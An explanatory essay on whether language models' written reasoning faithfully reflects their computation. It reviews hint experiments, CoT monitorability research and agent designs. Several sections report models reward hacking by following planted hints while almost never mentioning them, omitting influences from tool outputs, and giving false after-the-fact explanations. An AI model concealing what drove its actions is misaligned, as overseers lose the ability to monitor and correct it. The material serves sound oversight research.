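# Whether a language model's written reasoning reflects its internal computation, and the case for separating language, memory and control

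## How a language model produces text, and the four jobs it is given

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, often write out their working before they give an answer. Given a mathematics problem, a model may set up an equation, try a value, find a mistake and start over, in ordinary English. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or written reasoning. The model computes its answer by doing arithmetic on billions of numbers. The written reasoning reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, but it may not describe that arithmetic correctly, or at all.

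Whether a language model's written reasoning reflects its internal computation has become a practical question. When an AI system carries out long tasks on its own, developers typically have a second AI system monitor it. The second system reviews the first one's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Anyone who relies on that reasoning text needs to know where it comes from, which first requires understanding how a model produces any text.

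### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. For every token in the vocabulary, the model computes the probability that it comes next, given all the tokens so far, written $P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model that, after "So long and thanks for", assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

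The model first replaces each token with a long row of numbers. The rows then go through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes some information from earlier tokens' rows into each row, a step called attention, and then performs a small calculation on each row separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's row into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities. One complete run from input to probabilities is called a forward pass, and the numbers that pass between layers are called activations.

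The weights are another set of numbers, which the layers use to transform the rows. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed when someone later types a question. Only the input and the activations differ from one use to the next.

Llama 3.1-8B is a small model by current standards, with about 8 billion weights that anyone can download. It has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, 32 layers and a row of 4,096 numbers for each token, according to the tutorial *how llms process text* (2026). For an input of a thousand tokens, about four million of these numbers, called activations, pass from each layer to the next. No engineer assigned a meaning to any of them. The arithmetic that produces them is the internal computation that written reasoning may or may not describe.

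A forward pass produces only probabilities. The surrounding software turns these into text by sampling, meaning it picks one token at random in proportion to the probabilities (or with extra weight on the likelier ones). It then appends that token to the context, the whole sequence of tokens the model receives as input, and runs the model again. If the software picks "all" in the textbook example, the next pass starts from "So long and thanks for all", and "the" becomes the most likely next token. A 500-token answer takes 500 passes. The model receives its own earlier output in the same form as the user's question, as tokens in the context.

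Very little apart from the text carries over between passes. The weights do not change, and Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, calls the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, "essentially stateless". Software usually stores the activations for earlier tokens to save work, but it could recompute them from the text at any time. Those stored activations can feed only into higher layers. What layer 30 computed for one token can therefore reach layer 5 for the next token only by influencing which token is sampled at the top and fed back in at the bottom. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, stress that information has no other route from higher layers to lower ones. A choice among 128,256 tokens carries at most 17 bits of information, whereas the row of numbers it is computed from has 4,096 entries.

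A standard model also uses the same number of layers for every token, which sets a fixed limit on how many calculations it can do in sequence in one pass. On a long problem, it can therefore help the model to write down intermediate results. Some newer designs loosen this limit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers more than once (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*).

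### Where the reasoning text comes from

Written reasoning began as a prompting technique. Users found that, without any change to the model, it answered hard questions better if they added a line such as "Let's think step by step" or put a few worked examples before the question. The line made step-by-step text a likely continuation because the human writing in the training data contains a great deal of it. Once the steps were in the context, later passes could draw on them. This reasoning was ordinary output, so any training that had pushed the model to sound helpful and harmless had the same effect on its reasoning.

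Developers then began to train the reasoning itself, using reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the first results that convinced his team to the middle of 2023 (Pachocki, 2026).

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first model of the kind, R1-Zero, received each problem with an instruction to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. It made 16 attempts per problem. A rule-based program then gave each attempt a reward made of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for keeping to the format. For mathematics, correct meant agreeing with the known solution; for code, it meant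 passing a set of tests. The algorithm compared each attempt with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$, the advantage, sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that attempt. Suppose that four of the 16 attempts reach the right answer and that all 16 keep to the format. The format reward is then the same for all 16 and cancels out. If a right answer earns one point, each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Each attempt's advantage applies to the whole attempt, including both the reasoning and the answer.

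Training therefore shapes the reasoning only through the answer it leads to. A careful derivation gets the same reward as a muddled one that reaches the same number, or one whose steps had no bearing on the answer. The reward doesn't measure whether the text describes what the network computed, and it could hardly do so, since nobody has a correct description to compare the text with. Later recipes are often much the same. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) adds a minimum of 100 characters of reasoning, with any content, to stop the model from skipping straight to the answer.

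One consequence was visible in R1-Zero, whose reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese midway. The reward did not penalize this. For the next version, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language and accepted slightly worse performance. It also trained R1 on general requests, using other models as judges. Helpfulness was judged only on the final summary, while safety was judged on the reasoning as well. It is fair to say, then, that such training mostly rewards the final answer, though the extent varies between developers.

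OpenAI has a policy against grading a model's written reasoning during training, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks honest may learn to leave out the incriminating parts while it goes on misbehaving. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains this policy and discloses that OpenAI accidentally graded reasoning while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's analyses showed no clear loss in how well monitors could use the text. Anthropic made the same sort of mistake more than once, which Redwood Research criticizes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

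Training that makes answers more pleasing may also change the reasoning, even if no grader reads it, because the same weights produce both.

Korbak and colleagues compare reasoning text under this loose supervision to activations, because the algorithm shapes the text only by its contribution to a rewarded answer. Since the text is under no pressure to look good, it may contain things that training discourages in answers, such as an intention to cheat, and that is the main reason to read it. But this training doesn't push the text to be accurate either. The text has to be useful to the model, or at least not lower the score, and a useful text can still leave out most of what produced the answer.

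### A model in a loop

A language model only produces text, so to make it act, developers put it inside a program that carries out some of what it writes. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines the resulting systems, called agents, as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is any function the model can call by writing a request in a set format, such as a web search or a computer command. The program, often called the harness, carries out the request, adds the output to the context, and runs the model again.

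An agent of this sort has four jobs. The interface reads the user's request and writes the reply. Memory stores information from one step for use in later steps. The planner proposes actions, and the controller decides which to carry out, when to do so, and when the work is finished. Four separate programs could do these jobs, but in most current agents a single language model does nearly all of the work in one stream of text.

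Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes an example from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A user asks it to add an architecture diagram to the README, the file that introduces a software project. The model first produces some reasoning about adding the diagram and what that requires, then a request to run `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the context. This loop can repeat many times, with more reasoning and commands, until the model produces a message to the user instead of a request: "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture." The user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, and the loop starts again.

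The four jobs are easy to find in this stream. The model acts as the interface by handling the request and writing the closing message. It plans by reasoning about what the task needs. Codex also has a tool for recording a task plan, but the model writes that plan too. It also controls the loop through the kind of text it writes next, since a tool request continues the loop and a message to the user ends it. The harness has some control too, because it can confine commands to certain folders or ask the user for permission before running them, but it does not choose the next step.

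The growing context serves as memory. Codex sends the entire conversation with every request, including earlier tool calls and their results, so the service that runs the model need not store anything between requests. When the conversation approaches the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, Codex compacts it into a shorter list of items that represents what happened. Other agents keep notes in a file and load them back later. Anthropic describes a model playing Pokémon that kept tallies over thousands of game steps and continued from its notes after each reset of its context. Such a file is stored outside the model, but the same model writes and interprets its contents.

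The user cannot read all of this record. Codex receives the model's reasoning as a readable summary and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt. Its newer method of compaction also returns an encrypted item, which is supposed to preserve the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. The user therefore sees only a summary of the written reasoning, which is one step further from the computation than the reasoning itself.

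### The two questions

Suppose the agent had deleted a file it should have left alone. The harness logs every command, so an investigator could see exactly what happened and in what order, but not why. In a single-model agent, the only places to look for the reason are the text the model produced before the command and the activations, which are millions of unlabelled numbers per pass. Asking the model afterwards only produces more text by the same process.

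The first question is whether written reasoning reflects the computation that led to the answer or action, a property researchers call faithfulness. If it doesn't, the investigator may read a fluent, sensible explanation of why the file is gone that is still wrong. The question is becoming more pressing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) says that the company has so far relied partly on reading chains of thought to oversee its models, and expects this to become harder as the models grow more capable.

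The second question is whether a different design would require less trust in the text. Memory could be a database with a record of every entry, and a conventional program could check each proposed step against written rules before anything runs. In the case of the deleted file, an investigator could then look up which rule allowed the deletion and what the database held at the time, without relying on the model's account. How much this helps depends on which component chooses the step. If a language model still chooses it and the other components only pass it along, the investigator must again rely on what the model wrote to explain the choice, so the first question still applies in full.

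## What it means for written reasoning to reflect a computation

Someone reading a model's reasoning may want to know whether the steps are correct, whether the model followed them, or whether anything important is missing. A text can do well on one of these and badly on the others. Researchers have a separate word for each, but they use these words differently, which causes part of their disagreement about how far to trust written reasoning.

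### Faithful or merely plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes the plausibility of an explanation for a model's output from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that she takes to be the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind she could get, because she will act on it.

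People can't measure faithfulness by rating how good an explanation looks. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Checking whether explanations help users make better decisions doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in its input when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat the claim that a design is inherently interpretable as unproven until someone tests it.

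### Four answers to one scheduling problem

An invented example shows how the other terms differ. An agent has to schedule a one-hour meeting between Ana and Ben that starts on the hour. Ana is free from 9 to 12 and Ben from 10 to 1, so either 10:00 or 11:00 would work. Here are four pieces of reasoning the agent might write, each with an assumed account of what the network computed.

| Case | Written reasoning | What happened in the network |
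|---|---|---|
| Unused steps | "Ana is free from 9 to 12 and Ben from 10 to 1. Both are free from 10 to 12, so 11:00 works." | The network gives 11:00 for almost any morning meeting, because that hour was common in its training data. It would have given 11:00 after any text. |
| Missing reason | The same words | The network used the overlap to narrow the choice to 10:00 and 11:00. A note elsewhere in the context, that the director likes 11:00, then settled it. |
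| Private code | "qrs rst rs z s" | The letters q, r, s and t stand for starts at 9, 10, 11 and 12, and z for "take the later one". The network used every step to reach 11:00. |
| Wrong method | "Ana is free from 9 to 12 and Ben from 10 to 1. Take the later start and the later finish: 10 to 1. The last full hour starts at 12:00." | The network did exactly this, and got a time when Ana is no longer free. |

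The text is identical in the cases of the unused steps and the missing reason. It is unrelated to how the network got to 11:00 in the first case but describes part of the process in the second, so reading the text can't tell us which case we have. Nobody has the right-hand column for a real model, so evidence about faithfulness has to come from changing the input or the text and watching the answer, or from studying the activations.

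### Does faithful reasoning have to be correct?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call written reasoning faithful only if it meets three conditions together:

- Procedural soundness: the steps follow the proper standards for the task, such as logic, probability or law.
- Causal relevance: the answer depends on the steps. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and still get the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
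- Completeness: the text discloses all the relevant causes of the answer. They don't read this strictly. The text need not match the computation one to one, so long as it gives enough insight into the model's reasoning on that task.

Suppose we change the agent's text to put the overlap between 9 and 10. In the case with unused steps, the answer stays at 11:00, so the text fails on causal relevance. In the case with the missing reason, the answer changes, so the text passes that test but fails on completeness because it omits the director's note. Barez and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model has to add the sides of a triangle, 5, 12 and 13 cm. The correct sum is 30, but the prompt falsely gives it as 32. The model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning that it came from the prompt.

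The replacement test can miss a step the model used, because a network may have two routes to the same answer, so that removing one makes no difference. It can also make a step seem to matter when it didn't, because the edited text may be so unlike anything the model normally writes that the answer changes for an unrelated reason.

The definitions disagree about a text that accurately describes a wrong method the network used. Barez and colleagues would not call it faithful, because it is unsound. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) would. *Measuring AI Reasoning* defines a text as faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on, and as valid when each step is correct under the rules of the problem and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. To test faithfulness, a researcher changes a step that ought to matter and sees whether the answer changes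 as expected. She can test validity without examining the model, by redoing the arithmetic, running a proof checker or replaying the agent's tool calls.

Barez and colleagues include soundness because they have in mind doctors and lawyers who rely on the reasoning and need it to be both faithful to the model and correct. But an investigator trying to find out why an agent failed needs a faithful account of a mistaken method, and a definition that requires soundness excludes such accounts. Keeping faithfulness and validity separate serves both groups, since anyone who needs both can ask for both.

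Valid reasoning is also different from a correct final answer. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, used a classifier to look for contradictions between neighbouring sentences in the reasoning of seven models on four benchmarks. Their coherence score had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy. This is weak evidence because the study had only 28 model-benchmark pairs and the classifier catches only one kind of bad reasoning.

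### Whether a reader can use the text

The private code is faithful, complete and valid, but useless to anyone without the key. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores two more properties, each from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether a human with the user's language skills can follow the reasoning, even if it is confused or wrong. Coverage is whether the text contains every step a person with the user's expertise would need to reach the model's output. The paper scores them independently, so a coded text can get 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage if an expert who decodes it finds every step there.

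Coverage is whether the text includes the steps a reader needs to reach the answer, while completeness is whether it includes what influenced the model. The unused steps have full coverage because a reader can follow them to 11:00. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model rate the written reasoning of five reasoning models on hard questions the models had answered correctly. They chose hard questions because a model probably has to write out its steps to solve them. Every model averaged above 95% for both readability and coverage, so the texts are readable and contain a route to the answer. The researchers stress that these scores don't establish whether the models took that route.

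*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behaviour from the agent's internal record, such as its written reasoning. The text has to contain the relevant information, and the monitor has to be able to read it. The property can be almost anything. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes questions about outcomes (does this code cheat?), process (did the model apply this theorem?) and influence (why did it give this answer?). A claim that a text is monitorable therefore needs to specify both the property and the monitor.

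The table below applies these definitions to the four texts. Its last two rows are examples of monitorability to a reader who sees only the reasoning, one for an outcome and one for an influence.

| | Unused steps | Missing reason | Private code | Wrong method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible as an account of the answer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Faithful: reports what the network relied on | No | In part | Yes | Yes |
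| Causal dependence: answer changes with the text | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complete | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Legible | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Valid | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meets all three conditions of Barez and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Reader can tell whether the time suits both people | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reader can tell whether anything but their free hours decided it | No | No | No | Yes |

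The monitorability verdicts are rough, because a monitor can be right about a single text by luck, and a proper score covers many runs. The private code meets all three of Barez and colleagues' conditions only because Barez and colleagues assume that a human can read the text. The text with the wrong answer is the best of the four for oversight.

### How much the text has to contain

No text could be strictly complete. The small Llama model described earlier produces about 131,000 activations for every token. Writing these down at one number per token would take 131,000 more forward passes, each of which would produce another 131,000 numbers. Before reasoning models existed, Jacovi and Goldberg argued that an explanation approximates the process it explains, so it loses information, and somebody will always find a case where the two differ. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn"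 and propose asking instead how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and whether that is enough to be useful.

Several researchers have proposed standards under which written reasoning need only contain what its reader must know for a given purpose. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication and never writes down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its text is not fully faithful, but a monitor that already knows this fact loses nothing. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, consider a text detailed enough if an outside observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction. The research group METR, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, accepts a text that either contains every major step or acknowledges the clue the model used. METR would accept a text that works through the clue correctly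 even if it gives a false source for the clue, such as a dream.

The text meets Zaman and Srivastava's standard despite the missing reason, since anyone who reads it will predict 11:00. They accept that a text can allow this prediction and still omit a hint that changed the answer. They would call such a text incomplete, not unfaithful, because any short narrative has to compress a computation spread across a whole network. That is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know why the agent passed over 10:00. If the note about the director came from someone trying to manipulate the agent, the reader needed to know about the note, and the text doesn't mention it.

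*Correct but Incomplete CoT Explanations* describes experiments that inserted a key fact into the question. In many cases, models used the fact to get the right answer but left it out of the explanation, and a substantial share of these explanations still looked logically sound to human readers. Such omissions also occur when the model needs to write out its reasoning to reach its answer. Bürger and colleagues found that a patient's sex influenced diagnoses of this kind but almost never appeared in the reasoning.

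The difficulty with any purpose-relative standard is that someone has to fix the purpose in advance. Otherwise a defender of the model can dismiss every omission as a detail, and a critic can call every omission decisive. Bürger and colleagues ask that the text contain the "key" factors behind an answer, and concede that nobody has specified which factors are key. They get around this by choosing one factor before the experiment and measuring how much it matters. If $p_1$ is how often the model gives a certain answer with the factor present, and $p_0$ how often it does so without it, then at least

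$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of those answers owe something to the factor. Suppose the agent picks 11:00 in 90 of 100 runs when the director's note is in its context, and in 50 of 100 when it is not. Then $R$ = 0.4/0.9, or 44%, and at least 44% of the texts that end in 11:00 should mention the note. If only 11% do, the monitorability score is 0.11/0.44 = 0.25, where 1 would be a pass. The method can't identify which particular answers the note swayed. It also involves a judgement about what is large enough to count, and Bürger and colleagues ignore any factor that shifts the answer by 8 percentage points or less.

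This works for dangers people can name beforehand, such as cheating on tests or following a planted hint. It works less well for an investigator looking into a deleted file, because her question comes up only after the model has written its text, and probably nobody has measured how reliably the model reports the influence she suspects. If the text doesn't mention that influence, she learns very little about whether it was there.

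### Do people do any better?

People also reconstruct their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which psychologists had changed people's responses and then asked about them. In one, subjects wrote essays against their own opinions, and those who believed they had chosen freely to do so moved towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, these subjects gave their new opinion. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who report the causes of their responses often judge what would plausibly cause such a response, rather than remembering the process. Their reports are right when the real cause is plausible. The text in the scheduling example has the same weakness, because the agent would write the same words about the overlap whether or not the overlap affected its computation.

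Newer evidence suggests that people can report fairly accurately how they make some choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make a hundred choices between pairs of homes or pairs of films. Each option had nine attributes, such as size or traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the participants' choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Participants were also more accurate than paid observers who had seen all of their choices, which suggests that they weren't just inferring their reasons from what they had picked.

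None of this shows that a model has similar access to its own process. A language model has learned from human writing how people explain their choices, and it could produce a good explanation from that alone.

The timing also differs, because Nisbett and Wilson studied explanations of responses that people had already given. A model writes its reasoning before its answer, so the text can be part of what produces the answer. Similarly, the figures written down during long division are part of the calculation, though they don't show whether the person had already seen the answer on a neighbour's sheet. A model that deletes a file and is then asked why is more like Nisbett and Wilson's subjects.

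Models are also much easier to experiment on than people, because a researcher can repeat a model's choice with only one thing changed, which is impossible with a person. For example, they can run the same prompt a hundred times with the director's note and a hundred times without it, and count how often the note appears in the reasoning.

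## Whether models mention what influenced their answers

Most of the evidence on faithfulness comes from one kind of experiment. A researcher plants a hint in a question, checks that the hint changed the model's answer, and looks for any mention of it in the written reasoning. If there is none, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer, as the scheduling agent's text left out the director's note.

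### The hint experiment

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (D)".
3. Keep the case only if the model now answers D. If it stays with B or moves to A, the hint had no visible effect.
4. Check whether the reasoning from the second run mentions the hint. The checker is usually another language model, known as the judge.

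Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using models that predate reasoning models. Cornish and Rogers describe one version in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025): Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always (A), and the models gave plausible but unfaithful explanations.

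Suppose a researcher asks a model 200 questions with four options each. When given a hint, the model switches to the hinted option on 60 questions and to one of the other two options on 10. If its written reasoning mentions the hint in 24 of those 60 cases, the rate is 24/60, or 40%. But some of the 60 switches may be noise. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), models changed their answers about 1% to 5% of the time without any hint. Here, the 10 switches to the other two options average five per option, so about five of the switches to the hinted option would probably have happened without the hint. Excluding those five gives a corrected rate of 24/55, or 44%.

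This correction assumes that answer changes unrelated to the hint are spread evenly across all the options, which is wrong when the hint is correct. METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 difficult science questions twice, without hints. Of the 52 it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included a correct hint, the experiment would have counted those 16 changes as caused by the hint, and the reasoning as unfaithful for not mentioning it.

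### Anthropic's results

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 with six types of hint. Four were fairly neutral: someone's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, a visual pattern marking the right option, and metadata containing the answer. The other two, leaked grading code and a message about "unauthorized access" to the system, offered information the model should not have had.

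When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time on average and R1 39%, according to Anthropic. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% and 19%. Written reasoning that omitted the hint was substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Both models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Claude's rate was 44% lower, in relative terms, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on MMLU, which covers general academic subjects. R1's was 32% lower.

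Chen and colleagues then tested whether further training would make a model mention the hints more often. They trained it on hard mathematics and programming problems and rewarded only correct answers, expecting it to rely more on its reasoning and so write down more of what it used. The rate at which it mentioned the hints at first rose by 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA in relative terms, but it levelled off at 28% and 20%. This isn't very surprising, because mentioning a hint earned no extra reward.

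The last experiment concerned reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Chen and colleagues trained Claude on questions where the hint pointed to a wrong answer and the scoring program rewarded that answer. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of the prompts, but in over half of the training setups it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, the model is asked which of four things increases cancer risk, and the hint points to fish. The model argues at length for fish without mentioning the hint. This is more worrying than the averages, because a developer reading these texts to check whether training had taught the model to cheat would have found almost no sign of it.

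### Different rates for the same model

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in total. One hint only reordered the options, so Young left it out of the main count. The other five changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them (69.7%). The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size predicted almost none of the variation.

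Young also scored the same texts with a program that searched for telltale phrases such as "professor said". Three other models then judged the texts in which the program found none.

| What the hint gave as its source | Claude as judge | Phrase search, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
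| The automated grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is largest for expert opinion. The phrase search counts any text that mentions the professor, but Young asked the Claude judge whether the text depended on the hint to reach its answer. A text that mentions the professor but claims to reach the same answer independently would pass only the phrase search. Young argues in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, that a single percentage therefore isn't an objective property of a model.

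A user who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, models acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning and about 28.6% of the time in their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers.

For DeepSeek R1, Young's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that Young's hints were more explicit, that the judge was more generous, and that the hosted version of R1 may have changed. All of Young's hints were also wrong, whereas Chen and colleagues used both right and wrong ones. R1 responds very differently to the two, which probably contributed to the gap.

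Cornish and Rogers showed this with 445 logic puzzles about the order of objects, such as birds on a branch. They added a developer's note to the end of each puzzle, giving (A) as the correct answer. When (A) was wrong, R1's text mentioned the note in 283 of 299 puzzles, or 94.6%. When (A) was right, it mentioned the note in 2 of 146, or 1.4%. These figures include answers the note did not change. R1 could solve nearly every puzzle unaided, so a correct note usually agreed with the answer it would have given anyway, and not mentioning the note may have been harmless. Cornish and Rogers reply that the model still had to decide to ignore the note and should have reported that, but this standard seems too strict.

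How often R1 double-checked its work is better evidence. It double-checked in about 62% of puzzles without a hint, but in only 45% when the note was correct. The note seems to have made R1 check less, and R1 almost never mentioned it in its written reasoning. If other models behave this way, their written reasoning will be a poor guide to biases towards conclusions they were already reaching, and they may also check those conclusions less carefully.

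The note changed R1's answer to (A) in only 31 cases, and the text mentioned the note in 30 of them (97%). Chua and Evans found a rate of 59% for R1 when the hint was a professor's opinion. Published rates for R1 therefore range from 39% to 97%, depending on the hints, the questions and the judge.

The rate also depends on how many texts the researcher samples. Zaman and Srivastava had three small models answer each question many times and counted how often at least one of 16 texts mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it at least once almost 90% of the time. A model that mentioned the hint in a random 13% of its texts would also mention it at least once in 16 tries about 89% of the time. The rise from one sample to 16 therefore doesn't show why the other texts omit the hint, though Zaman and Srivastava take it as a sign that many single texts are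 merely incomplete. For hints in metadata or visual marks, more samples made little difference.

### Influences from tools and from planted reasoning

An agent gets much of its information from files, emails and search results rather than from the user's messages. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source matters in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They asked 15 open-weight models for a view on questions such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt also contained a cue about the user's leanings, such as being liberal or conservative. The same cue appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. It was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

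The judge counted a text only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, a stricter test than mentioning the cue. All 15 models produced such statements less often when the cue came through a tool than in a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Yet the answers followed the cue at broadly similar rates in all four conditions, between 43% and 58%. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

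Gema and colleagues wrote the tool call into the transcript themselves, so the models had not chosen to look anything up. An agent that chooses to search for information may say more about what it finds. Still, this result is the most relevant to the deleted file. If a line in a document led the agent to delete the file, the agent is less likely to mention that line in its reasoning than if the user had typed it.

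Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted the influence in the reasoning itself. They used 50 requests for lists in which three models almost always included a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning, and the model continued as if it had written the sentence. For Einstein, the inserted reason for leaving him out was either "extreme" (hatred for humans) or "plausible" (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name). Afterwards they asked the model why it had left Einstein out.

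| | Item still in the list, extreme reason | Item still in the list, plausible reason | Later explanation gives the extreme reason | Later explanation gives the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without a planted sentence, the item appeared in over 99% of lists, so the reasoning clearly affected the answers. The later explanations usually gave another reason, such as that Einstein overshadows other scientists. The rates in the last two columns may be somewhat too low, because Hao and colleagues seem to have asked the question after all 30,000 planted samples, including those where the list still contained the item. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1, which often kept the item in its list.

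Models are also trained to sound harmless, which may explain why they repeat a hateful reason less often than a mild one. Whatever the cause, an investigator should rely much more on the reasoning the agent wrote before it acted than on its answers when asked afterwards.

### Whether silence about an easy hint matters

All the planted hints in the tests by Chen and colleagues and by Young were easy to use. A model can read that the answer is D and raise the probability of D within a single forward pass, without writing anything about the hint. Its failure to mention the hint may therefore be weak evidence about tasks that a model can't do without writing out its steps. Anthropic expressed the same reservation about its own experiments.

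The lower rates on harder questions don't refute this argument. GPQA questions are harder than MMLU questions, but a hint that gives away the answer is equally easy to use on both. To test the argument, a researcher has to make the hint harder to use, as METR did in its August 2025 study.

METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. It replaced multiple-choice questions with competition-style mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, and kept only those a model had failed in all ten attempts, so a model that answered correctly when given a clue had almost certainly used it. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, two colleagues email about a puzzle in which a donkey eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8, and one colleague adds that the solution plus 4 is "the target answer". The model has to work out that the piece was 11 inches long and then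 add 4, which gives 15.

For each clue, METR measured how likely the model was to decode it when it had to answer immediately, without reasoning. The clues copied from Anthropic's tests were trivial to decode this way. The hardest clues were ones that a model decoded at most 1% of the time without written reasoning, but at least 95% of the time with it. The models often ignored the clues, so METR also used a rather unnatural prompt that pushed them to use whatever they found.

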